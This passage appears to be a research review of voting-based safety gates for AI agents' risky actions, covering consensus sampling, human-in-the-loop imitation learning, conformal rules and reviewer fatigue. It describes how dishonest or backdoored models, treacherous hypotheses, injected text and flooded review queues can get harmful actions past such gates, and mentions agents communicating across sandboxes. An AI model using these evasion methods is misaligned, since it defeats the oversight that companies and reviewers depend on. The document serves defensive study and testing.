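The bound is a multiple of the honest models' risk, so it is useful only when that risk is low. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai (2025) said that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, meaning tricked into ignoring their safety training. A bound ten times that is too high to be useful. He recommended the method for harms that an honest model would almost never cause by accident, such as a hidden message or a planted security flaw.

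Prompt injection is a poor fit for the same reason. Injected text in a support ticket that sways the honest models raises their risk on that ticket, which raises the gate's limit too. A backdoor, a hidden trigger trained into one model, is a much better fit because the other models don't react to it.

Even a small risk per request adds up over many requests. If every request were like the storage example, the chance of deleting at least one database over 1,000 requests would be 88%. If the honest models' risk were one in a billion, the chance over a million requests would be at most 0.5%. Retries also add risk, because an agent that asks again after each abstention is in effect raising R.

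Secrets can also leak a little at a time. The adversary's six options carry at most 2.6 bits per request, so leaking a 67-bit card number would take at least 26 requests. And the bound covers only outputs that are harmful on their own, so a dishonest model could spread an attack over several commands that honest models might also have written.

### A version that never abstains

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often and that dishonest models can exploit this. In their attack, the dishonest models give a harmless output a very low probability. This lowers the gate's chance of accepting it, so a harmful output becomes more likely by comparison.

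The dishonest model in the storage example already does this by assigning A and B zero probability. If it had given the same probabilities as honest model 1, the gate would have deleted the database 0.11% of the time and almost never abstained. The attack doubles that risk and causes nearly all the abstention, but it can't push the risk above 0.5%, because the theorem accounts for this attack.

Cui and colleagues' alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an output. It starts with the same R rounds. If they all fail, it keeps the rejected drafts with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities from the n models, and it returns the draft with the largest total.

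In the storage example n − s is 1, so the method compares the single highest probability for each draft, which is 0.6 for A, 0.499 for B and 1 for the deletion. The last step is meant to reduce the influence of dishonest models, but here it lets one dishonest model decide the outcome, because the deletion wins whenever it is among the two drafts kept. That happens in about 35% of the cases that get this far. The total risk rises from 0.21% to about 2.0%, well above the 0.5% that consensus sampling guarantees.

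Cui and colleagues tested both methods on simulated panels, with probabilities based on the outputs of small Qwen models. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs in which a safe model wrote the final response. An abstention lowers that rate as much as a response from an unsafe model does. Subtracting the safe responses and the abstentions from 100% separates the two:

| | Consensus sampling: safe model's response | Unsafe model's response | Abstains | Reliable version: safe model's response | Unsafe model's response |
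|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

Someone who needs an answer would prefer the reliable version. When the unsafe models colluded, they wrote about nine in ten of the few responses that consensus sampling returned, but a third of those the reliable version returned. Across all requests, though, the reliable version let through about twice as many responses from unsafe models, which matters more to someone guarding a database. Neither figure measures the rate of harm, since an unsafe model can write a harmless response.

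The safety proof has a gap that matters here. It bounds the risk by

R × μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where μ is the safe models' average risk and ρ is the chance that the final stage returns something harmful. Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. That works if Z stays above some fixed level. It fails if Z shrinks as outputs get longer or panels change. With Z at 0.001 and R at 100, the method reaches its final stage 90% of the time. In their own tests, consensus sampling abstained in 72–83% of runs. The reliable version goes to its final stage in exactly those circumstances, so the term they neglect applied to most of their runs.

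Cui and colleagues defend always answering by arguing that a system for mathematics or medical diagnosis is no use if it keeps declining. That is reasonable for a chatbot, whose user can ignore a bad answer, but a method that guards a deletion must be able to abstain to work as a gate. A company could still use the final stage by sending its choice to a person as a suggestion. Cui and colleagues also describe a variant that abstains half the time, at random, after R failures, which would reduce the risk in the storage example to about 1.1%.

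For models whose probabilities aren't available, they suggest having each model score the drafts instead. A dishonest model could lie about its score, like the agent in Lee and colleagues' test that claimed full confidence in wrong answers.

### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

An older scheme sends disagreements to a person and learns from the reply. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to act as a particular person would. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how that person chooses, each weighted by how well it has predicted her choices so far.

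At each step, the program takes a given action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the program asks the person to choose.

If the two honest models above were the leading hypotheses, the program would choose A with probability 0.5, B with 0.399 and U with 0.001, and ask the remaining 10% of the time. The probability that it acts without asking equals the hypotheses' overlap. Adding the dishonest model as a third hypothesis would make it ask 99.9% of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 1 and one round does the same, except that it abstains where this program asks.

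Asking the person limits a dishonest hypothesis, because the program learns from the reply. If the person chooses A, the dishonest hypothesis, which gave A a probability of zero, loses all its weight and can't force another question. In consensus sampling, by contrast, a dishonest model can force abstentions forever.

This scheme needs only one of its leading hypotheses to be correct. If one is, the program is never more likely to take an action on its own than the person would be to take it. Counting the times the program asks her to choose, a harmful action is at most twice as likely on any one step as it would be if she always chose.

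A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least a fixed fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct hypothesis stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is 1% and α is 0.01%, that probability is at least 99%.

They also prove that questions become rare. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

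|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so θ must shrink towards zero. But the limit is too large to help anyone plan a budget. With two actions and the same w and α, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so the program could ask at every step of any realistic deployment without reaching it.

Their limit on harmful events over a long run is just as loose because it depends on the same large number. With these values, it constrains an event only if the person's own chance of causing it is below one divided by a number with tens of thousands of digits.

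A simulation went much better than these bounds suggest. The program learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the person who normally chose them. A client would quit if there was clear evidence that the recommendations didn't follow her tastes. In 20 runs, the program asked for help about 487 times on average, out of roughly 12,300 requests, and no client quit. But the correct hypothesis was on the list from the start, and none of the others was designed to cause harm.

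Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their approach are that the list must contain the correct hypothesis and that someone must choose α without knowing w. They admit that no computer model of a real person will be exactly right.

Later work applies the idea to agents that pursue a goal instead of copying a person. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can earn a high reward even where some mistakes are permanent. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) lets a mentor take over when something happens that it has never seen before, because it can't rule out that the event leads to disaster. It needs the mentor on a smaller share of steps over time. A rule based on novelty wouldn't stop a dishonest model that waits for a familiar situation.

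### Could treacherous hypotheses outweigh the correct one?

A treacherous hypothesis predicts the person perfectly until a wrong prediction would do the most damage. In the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (2021) argued that his scheme limits what such hypotheses can achieve, because the correct hypothesis never makes the same wrong prediction. The leading hypotheses would therefore disagree at the critical moment, and the program would ask the person.

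Paul Christiano raised a hard case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis objects to the right action. Every decision then has one hypothesis disagreeing with the rest, so the program can't tell them apart and has to ask a person every time, even if N is astronomically large.

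Cohen accepted the count and said that his own bound was worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic, because ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most wrong hypotheses, perhaps half of them at a time. The outcome would then depend on how much weight the treacherous hypotheses have compared with the correct one.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that makes this precise for a person whose choices are predictable. If treacherous hypotheses have a total starting weight of at most ε and the correct one has at least δ, her rule needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, the second term is only 10. Christiano agreed with this count for that simple case, but he saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require at least about 10³⁰ questions.

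Their disagreement was about whether correct or treacherous hypotheses are simpler, which matters because such programs usually give simpler hypotheses more weight. Cohen expected the correct one to be simpler, because a treacherous hypothesis has to compute both what the person would do and when to betray her. Christiano answered that a part isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can search for and run a much longer one, so a brief description of something with its own goals might lead to an accurate model of the person that would take far longer to write down directly. Neither had evidence from real systems, and the question is still open.

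Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous hypotheses would strike. Cohen argued that they have no reason to spread out their betrayals, because doing so would use up the person's patience for the benefit of whichever hypotheses were left. If they all strike at once, a single question exposes them all. Christiano replied that a competent hypothesis would avoid a moment when many others strike, since the program is sure to ask then, and would choose a time when fewer do.

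Evan Hubinger suggested that treacherous hypotheses could all predict correctly until the correct one drops out of the leading group, then betray at the same time. Koen Holtman gave a numerical example. With ten billion equally weighted hypotheses and α at 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 count as leading, and the correct one is almost certainly not among them. With α at 10⁻¹¹, all ten billion count and the betrayal fails. This fits Cohen's theorem, which requires α to be well below the correct hypothesis's weight, but it means a bad guess about that weight can remove the protection completely.

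In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since argued against several claims that advanced imitation learning could cause human extinction, including the claim that a learner would turn deceptive. Even if they are right, a company would still have to worry about smaller disasters, such as losing a database.

The largest gap between the scheme and present AI is that the scheme uses billions of weighted hypotheses, while training a neural network normally produces only one network. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger expected such networks to behave very similarly, and Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, warned that all the leading models might make correlated errors. Cohen agreed that they might, and said he claimed a solution only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian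 reasoning)".

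## Which design choices make a gate harder to game, and what do they cost?

A company that buys its models from outside suppliers usually can't compute the probabilities that consensus sampling needs. It can still choose the voting models carefully, question whether their agreement is reliable and limit the information they receive. Each measure prevents some failures but reduces accuracy, takes time or requires people's attention.

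### Choosing voters that fail differently

Checking whether models share mistakes normally takes many questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure that needs none. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models and compressed the responses in pairs, because two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than apart. They then removed the part of this effect that came only from the texts' length and mix of characters. Models whose responses shared less structure also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks, though the link was modest.

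The study compared the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible five-model panels with panels of similar accuracy. The figures are averages per 100 questions.

| Matching votes needed | Wrong answers, diverse panels | Wrong answers, comparison panels | Questions answered, diverse panels | Questions answered, comparison panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
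| 5 of 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 29.4 | 30.0 |

With majority voting, the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the reduction was between 0.2 and 2 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. But on that benchmark the diverse panels also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and left 5.5 more unanswered.

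The benefit of a diverse panel is less clear at stricter thresholds. Under the four-of-five rule, most of the reduction in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions. Raising the threshold cut wrong answers far more than choosing a diverse panel did, but a unanimity rule left 70% of questions unanswered.

None of these tests included an attack. Models that write very differently can still follow the same injected text or lack the same record.

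### When the added voter is weaker

A company that wants variety may have to add a weaker model. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible three-model panel from pools of 20 to 30 models. A majority vote beat the panel's best member in 9.95% of panels on one benchmark, 4.68% on another and 0.61% on a third. In every panel, though, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong.

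Kim also tested a simple measure of diversity, the share of questions that two models don't both get right. It rose almost exactly as the models' average accuracy fell. A company that chose its panel by this measure would mostly choose weak models.

The cost of a weak voter depends on the voting rule. Let D be the average rate at which two of the three voters are wrong together, and F the rate at which all three are. If there is only one possible wrong answer, a majority vote is wrong at a rate of

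3D − 2F

Adding up the three pairs counts each case in which all three fail three times, so the formula subtracts two of them.

Suppose a strong voter is wrong 5% of the time, two weaker ones are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The average chance that a pair of voters are both wrong (D) is then 2%, and the chance that all three are wrong (F) is 0.2%. The majority is therefore wrong 5.6% of the time, slightly more often than the strong voter alone. A unanimity gate would pass only 0.2% of wrongful deletions, but it would block 39% of rightful ones, compared with 5% for the strong voter alone.

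Other ways of combining answers can avoid this loss of accuracy. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), voting between a model with about 80% accuracy and one with about 52% gave 73.15%, while a method that favoured answers with less uncertainty reached 84.81%. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports an exploratory finding that replacing a strong model with a weaker one improved results when a judge model picked the answer. Both methods give an attacker a new target. A dishonest voter can be very confident in a harmful answer, and a judge is a single point of failure, like the orchestrator in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

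### Looking for evidence against a unanimous vote

Even a well-chosen panel will sometimes agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) presents ProbeGuard, a system for finding such cases among medical questions. ProbeGuard works on top of an existing system that samples eight answers from one model and, if they differ, retrieves documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched in the first round for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong.

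When all eight answers agree from the start, ProbeGuard checks whether the reasons behind them support one another. It also has the model write search queries for evidence against the shared answer, retrieves documents, and generates all eight answers again using those documents.

Wang and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The final vote scored 0.512 on MedQA, and a score based on how the agreement formed reached 0.696.

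That comparison overstates ProbeGuard's advantage, because the underlying system stops only when the answers match or it runs out of rounds, so its final vote could hardly distinguish one answer from another. First-round agreement already scored 0.677. ProbeGuard's more useful result is on answers that were unanimous from the start, where its two checks together scored 0.685 and counting votes gives exactly 0.5.

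When the original answers were unanimous, the search for counter-evidence changed the majority answer in 14.0–26.5% of wrong cases, depending on the benchmark, and in 3.3–5.5% of right ones, so most wrong agreements survived. The documents seem to have mattered, because telling the model to challenge its answer without them changed none of the 746 votes. The check took a median of 114 seconds, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers. The main tests used an eight-billion-parameter model, so stronger models may respond differently.

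In the database example, once all five voters had approved the deletion, a similar check would look for recent logins or payments. This could reveal that the voters had honestly mistaken a live database for a test copy. The check would be less useful if an attacker could edit the records it searched. An attacker could also block a rightful deletion by planting evidence of recent activity.

Agreement within a more accurate panel isn't necessarily a better warning signal. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate on AIME 2024 than repeated samples of one model, but the AUROC of their agreement was 0.10 to 0.13 lower.

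### Flagging agreement that looks uncertain

Voters can agree on an answer while giving it only moderate probability. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in a system that sorts network traffic into four levels of danger. Its two voters are conventional classifiers, not language models. The system takes the more serious verdict when they disagree, and sends the case to a person when both say "Normal" but their combined probabilities are too uncertain.

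Taking the more serious of the two classifiers' verdicts left 1,793 dangerous underestimates among 82,332 records, and the classifiers had agreed in 90.6% of these. The uncertainty flag sent 6.79% of records to a person and lowered the rate of underestimates from 2.18% to 1.70%, assuming the person made no mistakes. This caught about one underestimate for every 14 records reviewed. In most of the remaining underestimates, both classifiers had chosen the same level, which was too low but above "Normal", and the flag didn't cover those cases.

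McDonnell and colleagues also replaced one classifier with a different kind. On network traffic, this reduced the correlation between the two classifiers' errors from 0.61 to 0.52, and underestimates became rarer. On hospital readmissions, it raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70, and underestimates rose by 3.1 percentage points. A company should therefore test a new voter on the gate's own task before assuming that its errors will differ from the other voters' errors.

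### Acting only when one answer remains

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones, and the size of the set determines whether the gate acts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied it to three models that debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Each model gave a probability for every option, and the system averaged these across the models. It acted if the set contained only one option and otherwise asked a person.

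The threshold comes from n questions with known answers. For each one, the system computes 1 minus the average probability that the models gave the right answer. It sorts these n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. On a new question, the system keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the right answer will be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 known questions and α at 5%, q is the 95th smallest score.

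The 95% guarantee covers all questions together, including those where the set holds many options and the system asks a person. It doesn't mean that when the set holds only one answer, that answer is right 95% of the time.

After the last round, the three models agreed on a wrong answer in 586 of 4,158 cases. The rule flagged 81.9% of these and 31.9% of the cases where they agreed on the right answer. About 4% of the unanimous answers it didn't flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers. Simply requiring an average probability of 95% worked about as well, flagging 79.4% of wrong agreements and 26.8% of right ones.

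The amount of human review varied widely by subject. In mathematics the system settled 98.2% of questions itself, but the rule flagged only 11.4% of wrong agreements. In law the system sent 93.8% of questions to a person. The models often gave the right legal answer a tiny probability, so by the last round the rule had to keep every option with an average probability of at least 0.3%.

The threshold is so low that one model misreporting its probabilities could force the gate to abstain and send almost any legal question to a person. If that model gives a second option a probability of just 1%, the option's average across the three models is at least 0.33%, which keeps it in the set.

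The guarantees for ProbeGuard and the conformal rule assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set their thresholds. An attacker can break that assumption by writing a support ticket unlike any of those cases, and a dishonest model could do it by behaving well on every known case and betraying the company on a new one. McDonnell and colleagues' flag has no such guarantee, and it fails if an attack makes the voters confident as well as wrong.

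### Keeping votes secret

Several experiments support hiding earlier votes, which prevents one voter's mistake from spreading to the others. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which part of a system had caused a failure. When they voted separately, they were unanimous in 0–39% of cases, depending on the model and the task. After reading the other agents' assessments of their own work, they were unanimous in 30–79%. With one model, the accuracy of individual votes rose from 20% to 36% after sharing, but the group's accuracy didn't improve.

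A running tally can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) reports that when agents could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. When agents could see who had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for its own 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%. A gate should therefore hide the tally and the authors until every vote is in.

Secrecy matters most on difficult cases. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models followed a group most often on the tasks they found hardest. Models that solved at least 70% of the tasks on their own conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in a classic experiment.

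Secret voting rules out discussion, which Becker and colleagues found sometimes corrects misinformed voters. It also can't prevent false agreement when every voter has read the same misleading ticket or already prefers the harmful action.

### Separating voters and removing the reward

Giving voters separate contexts has been partly tested. Isolating documents is supported by a proof, and Jin and colleagues tested counting independent sources. Closing every channel between voters is a proposal based on reasoning rather than testing. Each voter would need its own temporary files and read-only access to shared records, because separate sandboxes alone didn't stop OpenAI's agents from communicating. This setup would cost more to run.

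Keeping the gate's verdict out of the reward is also only a proposal, because the experiments on rewarding agreement didn't use safety gates. A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, reward only one for passing the gate, and compare how often each gets a harmful action past it.

The company would have to keep the verdict out of its training data as well. The drawback is that the agent may keep proposing actions that the gate will block. The company could train on cases whose outcomes people have checked separately, but those are slower and more expensive to collect.

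### What happens when people get too many cases

Most of these measures make a gate stop actions more often. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and the gate escalates 5% of them. At one minute each, human reviewers need a little over eight hours to check those 500 actions. An attacker who doubles the rate of disagreement raises that to 1,000 actions and nearly 17 hours. The company must then pay for more reviewers, leave cases waiting or accept quicker reviews.

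*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how quicker reviews might miss more harmful actions. In the model, a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases. Each further case lowers the chance of catching a harmful action by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Ten people who can each review 50 cases before tiring would catch every harmful action among 500 cases. With 1,000 cases, each person would review 100 and catch about 76% of harmful actions on average, but only 20% among their last ten cases. An attacker would therefore benefit most from getting a harmful action to the end of the queue.

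Turan's simulations also suggest that escalating every action can be less safe than escalating selectively. With a capacity of 50 cases, the simulated reviewer let through 39% of dangerous actions when reviewing all 125 actions, compared with 22% when reviewing 72% of the actions. No people took part, so these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve.

People seem to miss more dangerous actions after many approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which caught 89%, and the testers may have been less careful because they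 weren't protecting their own projects. Still, the 17% rate early in a session suggests that fatigue was only part of the problem.

Reviewers may also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. But the agents may have improved, and the researchers didn't measure code quality.

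The number of cases may matter less than how repetitive they are. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners who received automated reminders about patient care. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the chance that they accepted any given one by 30%, and repeated reminders lowered it further. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. The review *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading speed raises the risk of missed findings by 25%. If a reviewer normally misses 8% of harmful actions, a 25% increase would raise that to 10%, a much smaller effect than in Turan's model.

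The information reviewers see also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval requests often showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of its agent's plans but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. A gate could therefore show reviewers the consequence of an action, such as "this deletes a database that customers used today", and group near-identical cases. It could also limit how many cases one account can send to reviewers. When the queue is full, the remaining deletions should wait. If the gate approved them automatically, an attacker could fill the queue by forcing abstentions and get the same result as false agreement.

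### What a test should report

A test should report how often harmful actions pass and how often the gate stops harmless ones, because a single accuracy figure can obscure both failures. It should measure these rates first without an adversary and then with one. The table compares the earlier figures for the four-of-five database gate with a new case, in which an attacker adds text that sways each voter half the time.

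| | No adversary | One corrupted voter | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deletions that pass | 0.046% | 0.37% | 26% |
| Rightful deletions that the gate stops | 8.1% | 34% | 87% |

The first row should count only harmful proposals and the second only harmless ones. If harmful proposals are rare, a rate calculated over all actions will be low even for a gate that passes every harmful proposal.

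The test attacker should know how the gate works, be able to adapt, and try separately to get harmful actions approved and harmless ones blocked. The test report should include what the attacker controlled, such as one ticket, one voter or every copy of a model. It should also give the number of stopped cases sent to human reviewers, and the share of harmful ones the reviewers caught at normal and doubled workloads. The company can measure that share by planting known harmful cases in the review queue, much as Anthropic did.

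If none of 3,000 independent harmful proposals passes the gate, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar proposals would pass. In adversarial testing, the same result applies only to the attacks that the testers tried.
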